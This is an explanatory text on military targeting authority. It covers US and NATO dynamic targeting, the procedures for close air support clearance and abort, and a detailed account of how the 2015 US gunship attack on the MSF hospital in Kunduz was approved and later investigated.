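The passage helps much less when everyone complies as far as they can tell and the strike still goes wrong. Suppose the truck was in fact a crane. The analysts had a blurred picture, the duty officer had the analysts' assessment, and the pilots had a set of coordinates and a long warm shape on a screen. Each could reasonably have relied on the others, and the Air Force does not specify how much of the others' checking each should have repeated.

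### When the drone is armed

The U.S. Air Force notes that if the drone that finds the launcher carries missiles, its crew may complete the find and fix steps almost simultaneously, without needing another sensor. The crew may also complete the target and engage steps "without a lengthy coordination and approval process". The same applies to a jet with an advanced targeting pod, a set of cameras and lasers carried under the aircraft.

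With an armed drone, the strike might take eight minutes instead of more than half an hour. Nobody has to divert the radar aircraft, choose between the depot and the launcher, or describe the truck to pilots who have never seen it. The legal requirements are the same: somebody needs engagement authority, the target needs positive identification, and the rules on harm to civilians apply. But fewer people take part, and some of those left out would have been well placed to notice a mistake.

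How much this matters is debatable. The F-16 pilots would have seen the truck from another angle and with another sensor, which gave a hurried check on the analysts' work. The armed drone's crew uses the same camera to identify the truck and to aim the missile, so a mistaken identification can go uncorrected until the missile hits. But the crew has watched the truck continuously and knows where it has been and who has approached it. There is also no risk of a pilot picking out the wrong truck from a description over the radio. The Air Force's general rule would often favour giving such a crew engagement authority, since it may have both the best information and direct control of the weapon. The case for doing so is stronger when the crew has been watching for an hour than when it has just arrived.

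### The price of speed

A quick decision leaves less time to match the weapon to the target. The F-16s in the example carry bombs chosen for an ammunition depot, perhaps with fuses that delay the explosion until the bomb is through the roof. These may be a poor choice for a truck near houses. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack in dynamic targeting, which increases the risk of missing, harming civilians and hitting friendly troops. The pilots also face more danger, since nobody may have arranged the jamming and attacks on air defences that would protect a planned raid.

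The air component commander has to weigh these risks against the danger of waiting. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded port, the commander may accept a less suitable weapon and a less thorough plan in order to attack at once. The Air Force wants commanders to define acceptable risk early, before a target appears. It also observes that the more common problem with dynamic targeting is that it takes aircraft and sensors away from scheduled missions that may have mattered more. Staff who become absorbed in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing", attacking whatever appears with little thought for the purpose of the campaign.

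The number of targets makes careful approval harder still. Tollast and colleagues contrast counter-terrorism operations, which might produce a planned strike every few weeks and several dynamic ones a day, with industrial warfare, which may produce hundreds of targets a day. One European general described a wish to identify 3,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds. Not every target identified is struck, but no single officer could seriously consider even a tenth of them. Forces that want to work at this rate will have to delegate approval widely, rely more on criteria set in advance, or hand more of the preparation to software.

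### How a NATO member can refuse

NATO staffs use nearly the same steps, but between "engage" and "assess" they add "exploit", in which they gather intelligence from the results. The larger difference is that more governments are involved. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the North Atlantic Council, on which every member has a seat, approves the rules of engagement and the sets of targets that forces may attack. A host nation must consent to NATO's targeting activities on its territory. Each country's forces must also obey that country's laws.

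Governments often add national caveats, which are restrictions on what their forces may do in a coalition. Suppose the two F-16s belong to an ally whose government forbids attacks within a kilometre of housing. The coalition's duty officer has approved the strike and the coalition's rules allow it, but the ally's representative at headquarters refuses. This refusal, which officers call playing a red card, withdraws the ally's aircraft but leaves the coalition free to send another country's. If the target were a bridge, planners could reassign the mission the day before. But a launcher that will be back in its tunnel in fifteen minutes may escape because one country refused.

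NATO removed references to the "red card holder" from the 2021 edition of its doctrine, but this does not mean that members gave up the power to refuse. The same edition has a section on national approvals and sensitive targets, and its preface repeats that national laws apply. NATO also removed references to "vetting" because it considers this a national responsibility, which if anything leaves more of the process with governments.

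Members can also record reservations about the doctrine itself. The United States reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO targeting operations, because it defines "target" more narrowly than NATO does. It also declined to require a gender adviser's review before staff validate a target, and relies on intelligence, operations and legal staff instead.

One American reservation to NATO's text could change whether a strike is permitted. Suppose the launcher's crew drives it into a church that still holds services. NATO's text allows an attack on a place on the no-strike list only when the place is no longer used for its original, protected purpose, so the church would keep its protection. The United States rejects this wording because an enemy could then shield a weapon by putting it in any building that remained in normal use. In its view, military use ends the building's protected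 status. An American officer and an officer from a country that accepts NATO's text could therefore disagree about whether the attack is permissible, even if they agree on every fact in the video.

Some reservations are about smaller points of procedure. In NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the previous edition of the same doctrine, Italy insisted that positive identification of a dynamic target belongs in the fix step, which would have staff identify the truck before they look for aircraft to attack it. Germany wanted it to be "crystal clear" that attacking something on the no-strike list is not always illegal, because NATO may list a place for policy reasons. The distinction matters when someone has to approve a strike quickly, since political leaders can change a policy but cannot waive the law.

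Some unplanned attacks bypass this process. Tollast and colleagues describe "combat engagement", in which forces attack at a tactical level or within one component, largely under their normal rules of engagement.

### The editions in force

The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) summarises the revised targeting publication of 1 May. The new edition adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm, defines the term "target custody", and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process, not a type of mission. The summary does not mention a change in who holds engagement authority, but it refers to "recent dynamic targeting changes" without listing them all.

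The Air Force also took 50 revised definitions from *Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs' publication on targeting for all the services. The Pentagon has released the September 2018 edition, *JP 3-60* (2018), under freedom of information law. The Air Force's account of "updates" suggests that there is a later edition. The 2018 edition and the Air Force's 2021 text use the same six steps.

The British government still publishes the November 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017), on a page that keeps the date of its first posting. NATO's broader guidance on air warfare, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), is newer and dates from February 2026.

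The most detailed American procedures, in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), are not public. All four of the larger US services use the document, but the Pentagon restricts its distribution. The orders for a particular campaign name the officers who may approve a strike, and those orders are usually secret. Outsiders tend to learn who held engagement authority on a given day only if an investigation publishes it.

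## A close air support attack: what the ground commander, the controller and the pilot each decide

In close air support, the ground commander, not the air operations centre (AOC), normally decides whether to attack. The joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) then gives clearance, and the pilot releases the weapons. The three often see different things and may never have worked together, so they follow a fixed sequence of radio calls.

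The example missions in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) show these calls almost word for word. The 2014 edition revised the 2009 account of the types of control and added guidance on aborting an attack after launch. Today's procedures may differ in detail, but the basic framework lasted for at least some years. NATO's training standard, *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018), requires trainees to practise all three types of control described below, and in 2023 the U.S. Air Force still cited the Joint Chiefs' publication as the basis of a controller's authority.

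### Who asks for aircraft, and who sends them

In the first example, an infantry company faces an enemy platoon dug in 900 metres to the north. The supported commander tells the controller, who is with the company, to request aircraft immediately.

The controller can radio the request straight to the air support operations centre, an Air Force post that works with the army's senior headquarters in the field, such as a corps or division. Staff at the headquarters in between monitor the request and may meet it with their own weapons or refuse it. Their silence counts as consent. The senior ground headquarters then approves the request and may redirect aircraft already scheduled to support its units. If none are available, the request goes to the AOC, whose staff can launch more aircraft.

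The people who request air support do not choose the aircraft. In another of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's examples, a machine gunner pins down a small reconnaissance team, which asks for helicopters. None are available, so the team gets one F-16 that can stay for ten minutes. Its pilot is the junior member of a pair whose leader is refuelling.

Haste at this stage can lead to friendly fire. The Joint Chiefs report that this has happened after controllers put friendly positions into a request, intending only to give the aircraft an initial place to fly to. They warn controllers never to enter a friendly position as the target location.

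### What the ground commander decides

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the supported commander holds the "authority and responsibility for the expenditure of any ordnance on the battlefield". This includes bombs from aircraft that belong to someone else. The Joint Chiefs want the lowest-level supported commander to decide where possible, though a senior commander may keep the decision or set limits on it.

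Before an attack, the commander and staff assess the risks. They consider how old their information is, where friendly troops and civilians are, how far they trust the source of the target's location, and which weapons the aircraft carry. They may decide against an air attack. If they go ahead, the commander delegates weapons release authority to the controller for specific engagements.

A controller therefore needs both a personal qualification, which lasts as long as they keep up the required training, and authority delegated by the commander, which covers only particular engagements. A controller with permission to clear an attack on the platoon, for example, could not use it to clear one on a row of lorries in the next valley.

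The commander's responsibility is most explicit when weapons will land near friendly troops. An attack is "danger close" if friendly troops are within the distance at which the weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of incapacitating a soldier. The controller must then pass the commander's initials to the pilot to show the commander accepts the risk. The standard attack brief has no equivalent entry for a risk to civilians.

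### The attack brief and the readback

Two F/A-18s arrive to help the company. The lead pilot reports what weapons they carry and says they can stay for 35 minutes. The controller warns them about an active surface-to-air missile launcher and explains the plan. Each aircraft is to drop two bombs, with 30 seconds between aircraft so that the controller can judge the first attack before clearing the second.

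The controller then reads out the standard nine-line brief, normally in three groups of three:

| Line | What it conveys | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the attack run starts | A point called Mazda |
| 2 | Heading to the target, and any limit on which side the aircraft may manoeuvre | 270 degrees, left |
| 3 | Distance to the target | 12.1 nautical miles |
| 4 | Height of the target above sea level | 350 feet |
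| 5 | Description of the target | A platoon of infantry, dug in |
| 6 | Location of the target | Grid reference CM 367 971 |
| 7 | How somebody will mark the target | White phosphorus |
| 8 | Direction and distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops | South, 900 metres |
| 9 | How the aircraft should leave | Turn left and return to Mazda |

The restrictions that follow require the pilots to attack on a heading between 285 and 330 degrees, stay above 3,000 feet, and have their bombs land at 50 minutes past the hour. On those headings, a bomb that overshoots will land farther from the company. Friendly artillery will fire at the missile launcher during the attack.

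The lead pilot must read back line 4, line 6 and all the restrictions, because a small mistake in these can send a bomb to the wrong place or an aircraft into the path of a shell. The grid reference in the example is in hundreds of metres. If its last three figures were 962 instead of 971, the bombs would be aimed at the company itself. NATO procedure also requires the pilot to read back line 8, the position of the nearest friendly troops.

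For an attack on coordinates, every pilot who will drop a weapon must read the coordinates back from the aircraft's system or from the weapon, if the aircraft allows it. This catches typing errors as well as mishearing, whereas a readback from a notepad would catch only mishearing.

A correct readback does not show that the target is right. In another example, the crew of an F/A-18 spot people firing mortars and send the controller their coordinates. The controller plots the location, gets approval and repeats the coordinates in the attack brief. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count that repetition as the readback, and the crew only have to confirm that it matches the figures they sent. If the crew had mistaken well-diggers for a mortar team, they and the controller could still have agreed on the coordinates.

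### How both sides confirm they mean the same target

In the next step, which controllers call "correlation", the controller must confirm that the crew have found the correct target, or the correct mark to measure from. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require correlation for every close air support attack, but what it involves depends on the method.

In a "bomb on target" attack, the crew must see the target or a mark near it, either by eye or with a sensor. When white phosphorus lands near the enemy platoon, the lead pilot reports seeing it, and the controller tells him or her to aim 100 metres south of the mark. The second pilot aims 50 metres west of the leader's bombs, and neither pilot has to see the soldiers in their trenches.

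If there is no mark, the controller may talk the pilot towards the target, usually from a large landmark to smaller ones. The Joint Chiefs suggest giving two directions and then asking a question that only someone looking at the right place could answer, such as which way the first vehicle is facing. They also advise controllers to say "the third vehicle is your target" instead of "that's your target", because a pilot looking at the wrong vehicle would accept the latter.

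In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the crew does not have to find the target. Correlation is complete once they have correctly read back the coordinates, the height and the restrictions. This is faster and can keep aircraft away from enemy defences, but the pilot does not look at the target independently, so the accuracy of the attack depends heavily on whoever produced the coordinates.

The reconnaissance team's controller uses both methods. The machine gun is hidden in a featureless field of tall grass and the F-16 has little time, so the controller starts with coordinates. The first bombs land about 25 metres west of the gun. The pilot can now see the impacts, so the controller switches to "bomb on target" and asks for another attack 25 metres east of them, after which the enemy stops firing.

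Equipment can help with correlation but may also introduce errors. A controller can point a laser at the target for a laser tracker on the aircraft to find, but the tracker may lock on to the laser device itself, which is usually beside friendly troops. The Joint Chiefs therefore forbid crews to identify a target by laser tracker alone, and controllers still have to ask what the pilot sees. Live video from the aircraft is a better check because the controller can see where the crew are pointing their camera.

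### Three types of control

The type of control determines what the controller must see before giving clearance, and whether one clearance covers one attack or several. Any type can be used with either method of attack, "bomb on target" or "bomb on coordinate".

| | What the controller must see | What the clearance covers | Words of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | The target and the attacking aircraft, on every attack | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
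| **Type 2** | The target, or accurate live information about it from somebody else | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| **Type 3** | The target, or accurate live information about it from somebody else | Several attacks in one engagement, within set limits | "Cleared to engage" |

The attack on the enemy platoon is Type 1. As each pilot calls "in" to announce the final run, the controller spots the aircraft, checks that it is lined up with the target and judges whether its bombs could endanger the company. The controller says "cleared hot" only after these checks. Before then, the controller may say "continue", which means the pilot should keep flying the attack but not release any weapons. Controllers may use the word "cleared" only when they intend the aircraft to drop or fire weapons, in case a pilot hears only that word.

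A "cleared hot" call can cover a pair of aircraft attacking together if the controller says so. A crew needs a new clearance for another pass, even if its bombs missed and the target is the same.

Type 2 control suits bad weather, darkness and weapons released from far away. In one example, the cloud base is 500 feet above the ground. The controller can see an enemy trench, but it does not appear on the available imagery, so the controller works out its position from a map. Two F/A-18s then prepare to drop satellite-guided bombs from above the cloud. The controller cannot see the aircraft, and the pilots cannot see the trench. The controller still clears each attack, but relies on the map reference, the readback and the bombs' guidance.

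Under Type 3 control, the controller may set a time window, an area, permitted headings and a particular set of targets. Once the crew have read back these limits and the controller is satisfied that they have the right targets, the controller says "cleared to engage", and the crew may then attack repeatedly without asking again. They report when they start and finish. The pilot decides when to attack and may choose among the approved targets, which makes Type 3 a useful comparison for autonomous weapons. The controller must keep monitoring the engagement and can abort it at any time.

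The Joint Chiefs of Staff reject ranking the three types of control from safest to most dangerous, because the risk depends on the situation. Watching the aircraft's nose helps a controller predict where an unguided bomb will fall, but a satellite-guided bomb steers towards its coordinates wherever the aircraft is pointing. The Joint Chiefs therefore advise against using Type 1 with satellite-guided bombs. Their argument against ranking is convincing for Types 1 and 2, but Type 3 removes the fresh decision before each attack. If a family walked into the area between the second attack and the third, nobody would have to ask the controller whether the third should still go ahead.

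The commander may choose the type of control or delegate the choice to the controller, and senior commanders can forbid certain types. A controller who wants to change the type after a pilot has begun the final run should abort the attack and brief the crew again.

NATO requires at least 12 successful practice attacks to certify a new controller, at least six of them with real aircraft. Only one has to be Type 3, the type that leaves most to the pilot, and that one can be done entirely in a simulator. Countries may demand more, and NATO commanders can require extra training before a controller deploys.

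### When the controller is in the air, or absent

A specially qualified pilot or crew member can also act as a controller from the air. The controller on the ground may hand over some jobs and keep others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work into briefing the aircrews, keeping aircraft apart, marking targets and giving final clearance. They insist that everybody know who has the authority to give final clearance, and advise against the phrase "joint control" because it is ambiguous.

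With prior agreement, an airborne controller who holds final clearance may in effect clear his or her own attack, doing two jobs normally split between people who check each other. The airborne controller must at least announce the final run, which gives the controller on the ground a chance to abort.

When no qualified controller is available, the request can still go forward if the ground commander accepts the extra risk, with a warning that the crew will be working with untrained people. The crew must ask questions to get the information for the brief, and may set their own restrictions to protect troops and civilians. They should also tell the soldiers to say "abort" if anything looks unsafe. Nobody on the ground can give formal weapons release clearance, so much more depends on the pilot's judgement.

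### Positive identification and harm to civilians

Finding the place the controller described does not establish that the people there are lawful targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name failure of positive identification as the primary cause of collateral damage. They give planners and controllers five questions to help decide whether the expected harm is proportionate:

1. Can I positively identify what I want to attack?
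2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental concerns within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or way of attacking reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

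The supported commander keeps the authority to attack, but a controller's answers can strongly influence the decision, especially on the third question, since few infantry officers know as much about bombs as a controller does. A controller might suggest a smaller warhead, or a delayed fuse that makes the bomb explode below the surface and throw fewer fragments. The controller might also suggest moving the aim point away from a house, if the bomb would still have the effect the commander wants, or attacking in a direction that would carry a stray bomb away from the house.

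The fourth question is hard to answer in a firefight. Only a certified analyst may produce a formal estimate of collateral damage, and the rules of engagement specify which commander must approve it. Even a formal estimate leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs do not require one for direct-fire weapons of up to 105 millimetres, including rockets and aircraft cannon, because the danger comes mainly from where the rounds land rather than from each round's blast. The law of war still applies in full, but the only estimate may be an informal judgement by the people on the radio.

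"Troops in contact" means that friendly soldiers are under effective fire. The call signals that the situation is urgent, but the pilot and controller must still avoid civilian casualties.

Under Types 2 and 3, the controller may rely on a scout or a drone crew to identify the target. If the information comes from only one source, the Joint Chiefs want the commander's staff to check it. In the invented farm strike at the start, everybody relied on one analyst who had seen a tube on a roof. A staff check could have exposed that weakness if the staff had evidence other than the same video.

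### Refusing, aborting and assessing an attack

The crew must check that the location in the brief matches the area where they expect the target to be. They choose their own tactics within the controller's restrictions and may suggest a different weapon or time. They can reply "CANTCO" (cannot comply) to a brief sent by data link. Clearance allows the pilot to release a weapon but does not require it, so a pilot who is cleared hot and then loses sight of the mark can fly past without dropping anything.

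The controller must abort the attack if the aircraft is lined up with the wrong target or friendly troops appear to be in danger. After the pilot calls "in", everybody else should stay off the radio until the controller clears or aborts the attack, except to call an abort. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "anyone can and should call an abort" whenever they think it necessary, so a private who sees children near the trench may stop the attack if he or she can reach a radio on the right frequency.

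Stopping a weapon after launch is much harder. Crews can change the course of some guided weapons slightly in flight, but they can move them less the later they start, and close air support weapons typically land in less than 30 seconds. If a weapon takes 27 seconds to land and a child appears 10 seconds after launch, 17 seconds remain for the controller to recognise the danger and call "abort", and for the crew to react and steer the weapon somewhere else.

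Diverting a weapon after launch also requires somewhere safe to send it, so the supported commander must approve a post-launch abort plan before the attack, including the alternative impact point and the ground between it and the target. The controller must explicitly authorise the crew to carry out the plan, whereas a headquarters can approve a request for aircraft by staying silent.

The Joint Chiefs consider the Hellfire missile suitable for this procedure, but advise against using it with some common laser-guided bombs. They call the procedure a last resort because moving the impact point can endanger other civilians or friendly troops. They also tell staff not to present it to decision makers as a viable way to reduce collateral damage. Otherwise a commander might approve a doubtful attack, believing that somebody could still call it off after launch.

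After the bombs land, the controller judges whether they had the effect the commander wanted. Smoke may hide the target for several minutes. The crew may have a better view through their sensors, so the Joint Chiefs do not specify who should make the assessment. The Joint Chiefs tell controllers to report only what they can see and not to assume the enemy is dead, since the enemy may be trying to deceive them. The standard report covers the enemy's numbers, activity and location, the weapons used and the damage observed. It has no separate entry for civilian casualties, so a controller would have to add them as a remark.

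### Who has the last word

The division of authority is clearer here than in many dynamic strikes, because each decision has a named holder:

| Decision | Who holds it | What they need to know | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request air support** | Supported commander | Where the enemy is, and whether other weapons would do | Headquarters above, by refusing |
| **Send particular aircraft** | Senior ground headquarters and air support staff | Competing requests and aircraft within reach | The same staff, by diverting the aircraft |
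| **Attack this target and accept the risk** | Supported commander | What the target is, where troops and civilians are, and what the weapon will do | A higher commander |
| **Confirm the target with the crew** | Controller, with the crew's answers | Correct coordinates, or a target or mark that the crew can see | Controller or crew |
| **Clear the release of weapons** | Controller, by delegation | That the requirements for the type of control are met | The commander, or anyone who calls an abort |
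| **Release the weapon** | Pilot | The clearance, the restrictions and the location of the target | The pilot, or anyone who calls an abort in time |
| **Divert the weapon in flight** | Crew, under a plan the commander has approved | A safe impact point and the seconds remaining | Usually nobody |
| **Attack again** | Controller under Types 1 and 2, pilot under Type 3 | What the last attack did, and whether anybody has moved | Anyone who calls an abort in time |

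Control is shared in that an attack normally needs the agreement of the commander, the controller and the pilot, and any one of them can prevent it. The commander makes the final decision on whether the target is worth attacking and how much risk to accept. Under Types 1 and 2, the controller makes the final decision on whether to permit each attack. The pilot always makes the final decision to release the weapon, and under Type 3 also decides when to attack within the limits.

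The arrangement protects people best when the commander, the controller and the pilots have separate sources of information. In the attack on the platoon, the controller can see the target and the aircraft, and the pilots can see the mark. In the attack through low cloud, all of them depend on one map reference. The pilots have the right to refuse in both cases, but above the cloud they are unlikely to discover a reason to refuse.

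## The 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital

At 02:08 on 3 October 2015, the crew of a US Air Force gunship began firing on a hospital in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz. The hospital belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). This was a close air support mission, so the ground commander, the controller and the pilot could each have prevented the attack. The US military had listed the hospital as a protected site a year earlier, and at least 35 people in the American and NATO commands had received its location by email that week.

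The most detailed account is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). A team under Major General William Hickman finished it in November 2015, and the military released it the following April with many passages blacked out. MSF (2015) published its own review, based on emails, phone records and interviews with staff.

### An email that did not arrive

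The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September. Two nights later, US Special Forces and Afghan special units fought their way into the city and occupied the police chief's compound. They expected to stay for 24 hours. By the evening of 2 October they were still there, after almost four days of fighting with little rest, and the aircraft supporting them had run out of ammunition.

MSF had emailed the hospital's coordinates to the US Department of Defense, the US Army in Kabul and the Afghan government on 29 September. Both American recipients confirmed they had passed the coordinates on. The hospital had also been on the no-strike list since October 2014, but the staff who planned and approved the Kunduz operation did not consult the list.

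The replacement aircraft was an AC-130U, a converted transport plane that circles a target and fires cannon from its side. It took off 69 minutes early, so its crew had no briefing and no map of protected sites. At 18:47, an officer at the special operations air headquarters emailed the crew a file that showed the hospital. The email had not arrived when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the email reached the recipient's computer only on 4 October. The broken link also stopped the aircraft from sending live video to headquarters.

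The broken link is only a partial excuse. Before it failed, headquarters staff had more than two hours to ask whether the crew had the file. After it failed, they could have read out the hospital's location by radio, which still worked. The crew could also have asked for the list of protected sites, since they knew they had left without one.

### How the crew settled on the hospital

At about 18:00 on 2 October, an Afghan special unit gave the American ground commander the coordinates of a compound belonging to the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence service. The unit planned to clear the compound that night and wanted air support. The commander agreed, provided the support was part of the overall defence of the forces. He could see neither the compound, which was about 500 metres southwest of his position, nor the hospital, which was about 930 metres away in nearly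 the same direction.

The controller passed the coordinates to the gunship at about 01:00. The crew were flying a wide circle to avoid a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate, and the coordinates pointed their television camera at an open field. The camera operator searched nearby and found what he called "the only large complex in the area", which was the hospital. The fire control officer then entered its position in the aircraft's targeting system.

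The navigator told the controller that the coordinates led to a field and that the crew could see a large compound 300 metres to the southwest. The navigator asked whether the compound was the target, and the controller said yes about 15 seconds later. In that time, according to the investigators, the controller had asked the ground commander, who had asked the Afghans. None of them could see the compound on the crew's screen, and the navigator had not given them its coordinates.

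The crew counted nine people walking around. When the navigator reported this, the controller immediately replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, "so those 9 PAX [people] are hostile." Nobody had reported a weapon or a hostile act.

The best chance to correct the mistake came a few minutes later, when the gunship moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. The camera operator entered the original coordinates again, and this time they led to the correct target, the intelligence compound. He thought the hardened building looked like a county prison. He told the crew that he wanted to be "100% sure" before they started declaring people hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot did not respond.

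The navigator asked the controller for a better description, but he gave him out-of-date information, saying that the coordinates had led to an open field, and did not mention the second building. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate to the north, while the crew could see a vehicle gate only on the south side of the intelligence compound. They decided that the hospital fitted the description better. One of them later wrote that they had known this with "100% certainty".

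The description had passed from an Afghan official through an interpreter to the ground commander, then to the controller and finally to the navigator. The published report does not make clear why it put the gate on the north side. When the description conflicted with the coordinates, the crew followed the description. It would have done little harm if they had used it only to check the coordinates.

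### How the strike was approved

The controller's requests were vague from the beginning. He said the ground commander wanted to "lighten the load" for the Afghans, and later spoke of "softening the target". The fire control officer asked whether this meant they should shoot, and the navigator did not know. The controller explained that the commander wanted to destroy any targets that might impede the Afghans' success. The camera operator said this could mean "people with weapons or just anybody".

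Meanwhile, the Afghan unit had set out for the intelligence compound in a convoy of 14 vehicles. The ground commander had asked the gunship's crew to follow its progress. At about 02:00 he heard heavy gunfire, and an Afghan officer urged him to "strike now". He later told the investigators that he believed the convoy had come under fire about 600 metres from its destination. The crew could see on their infrared sensor that the convoy was about nine kilometres away and that nobody was shooting at it.

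The controller then asked the crew to attack the people and the building, and gave the commander's initials. The navigator asked which rules of engagement applied, and the controller said self-defence. The crew also asked him to confirm that he meant the large T-shaped building. He confirmed this, though he had not seen the building. He told them they were clear to engage, and the aircraft commander consented.

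The controller, on his first deployment in that role, never gave the standard attack brief. He did not tell the crew that nobody on the ground could see the target. He also referred to the building "that your sensor is on right now", which suggested that he was watching their video, but his team's video receiver lacked batteries.

### Thirty minutes of firing

The crew fired 211 rounds. MSF reports that 105 patients and about 150 staff were in the hospital compound, and that surgeons were using the quiet night to catch up on operations. Staff recalled that the intensive care unit, where some patients were on ventilators, was hit first.

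Several people had enough information to stop the firing before it ended:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **02:07** | A crew member radios the target's coordinates to the air headquarters, where nobody acknowledges or plots them |
| **02:08** | The crew open fire |
| **02:19** | MSF's representative in Kabul phones an officer at the special operations headquarters at Bagram to report the attack |
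| **Next few minutes** | Headquarters staff ask the crew for their target's coordinates and whether they have hit the hospital |
| **02:25 or 02:33** | Headquarters staff realise that the target is the hospital (the investigators give both times) |
| **02:38** | The controller passes on the ground commander's order to cease fire |

A member of the headquarters staff asked the crew to confirm that there had been no effects on "the Kunduz Trauma Center to the south". The crew replied that all the effects were in and around the T-shaped building. The question was based on the assumption that the hospital was somewhere else, so the answer seemed reassuring and left the assumption uncorrected.

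Fighting across the city gave headquarters staff good reason to be unsure who was attacking what, but they could have ordered a pause while they found out. The investigators concluded that no emergency required the gunship to keep firing, and no friendly troops were near the building.

MSF estimates that the attack lasted an hour or more. Its phone log includes a text message sent at 02:56 to insist that the strikes stop, and another at 03:13 to report that they had. The American figure of 30 minutes comes from the gunship's recorder and is more precise, if the recording is complete. Oxygen tanks and chemicals fed the fire, which burned for hours, and explosions inside the hospital may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

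The investigators reported at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2016) later put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* states that the US government relied mainly on MSF for these figures and did not verify them independently.

### What each person left to somebody else

The table below shows what the main participants knew and how they could have intervened. The middle column is partly inferred from their behavior.

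| Post | What they knew | What they relied on | How they could have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ground commander** | He could not see the building or the convoy, and his force had received the hospital's location | The Afghans' reports, and the crew's ability to find the right building | Refuse the strike, or ask for the coordinates of the building on the crew's screen |
| **Controller** | He could not see the building or the crew's video | The commander's account of the target, and the crew's match | Withhold clearance |
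| **Camera operator** | The original coordinates led to a different building | The navigator to resolve this with the controller | Press the objection until somebody answered it |
| **Navigator** | The camera operator's doubts, and the position of the building the crew were watching | The description of the gate and walls | Tell the controller about both buildings and their coordinates |
| **Aircraft commander** | The convoy was far away, and nobody at the hospital had done anything hostile | The ground commander's judgement that the people were hostile | Withhold consent to fire |
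| **Air headquarters** | The hospital's location and, from 02:07, the target's | An email that nobody had confirmed | Compare the two locations |
| **Special operations headquarters** | The hospital's location | A mistaken belief that the Afghans were going to a prison in the south of the city | Watch the right area with a drone, or order a pause at 02:19 |

Of the people in the table, the camera operator came closest to preventing the attack, though he had the least authority. The two commanders, who had the most, did not ask the questions that would have exposed the problem. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan criticised both commanders for failing to keep track of the situation and held that each had a duty to know that the compound was protected.

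The special operations headquarters had a drone available, but it was watching the prison in the south until late in the attack because staff had misunderstood the Afghan plan.

### Violations of the rules and the law

The rules of engagement that the ground commander cited allowed him to use air strikes to defend American troops and certain Afghan partners from attack. A strike on a building to prepare for an advance needed the approval of General John Campbell, who led both the US and NATO forces in Afghanistan. The investigators found that the ground commander had wilfully violated the rules. They considered his account of the convoy "internally inconsistent, implausible" and contradicted by other evidence. They also faulted the aircraft commander, who could see that there was nobody to defend.

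The investigators found that both men had broken the law of armed conflict by failing to distinguish between fighters and civilians. They also judged that the crew had failed to take feasible precautions. The crew had watched the hospital for over an hour, had recently refuelled, and could have asked for more information. The building was brightly lit, and the people around it were behaving normally. MSF had put two of its flags on the roof, but the hospital had no red cross or red crescent that the crew could see at night.

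The investigators held that, on the evidence available to the two commanders, it was unreasonable to regard either the hospital or the intelligence compound as a lawful military target. The crew mistook the hospital for the compound, but the attack would have been unlawful even if they had found the right building. Public accounts that describe Kunduz simply as a case of mistaken identity leave out the ground commander's lack of adequate grounds for attacking the compound.

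U.S. Central Command accepted that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but denied that this was a war crime. It said the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts", such as deliberately targeting civilians or protected buildings. KPBS (2016) reported that MSF disagreed. In November 2015 MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", though MSF acknowledged it did not know what had happened in the cockpit. The crew's recorded conversations are strong evidence that they did not know the building was a hospital. They argued over what it was, called it a prison and repeatedly asked what the controller wanted.

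### Sixteen people disciplined, and no independent inquiry

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. Campbell dealt with 12 of them and sent the investigation to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command. Votel considered action against five people who had returned to the United States, including one officer who was also among Campbell's 12. The penalties included removal from command, written reprimands, counselling and retraining. Boards also reviewed whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. Nobody faced criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *About 26 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack* (2016). Its text gives the number disciplined as about 16, despite the headline.

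U.S. Central Command said these administrative penalties were justified because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures and other factors had contributed. It also pointed out that a reprimand can damage an officer's career. The argument is weakest for the ground commander, given the finding that he wilfully broke the rules of engagement. Not knowing that the building was a hospital does not explain why he ordered an attack without the authority to do so.

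On 7 October 2015, MSF called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that investigates alleged serious violations of the laws of war. The commission offered its services, but MSF said a month later that the American and Afghan governments had not consented. RFE/RL reported when the Pentagon's own investigation results came out that the Pentagon had rejected calls for an independent one.

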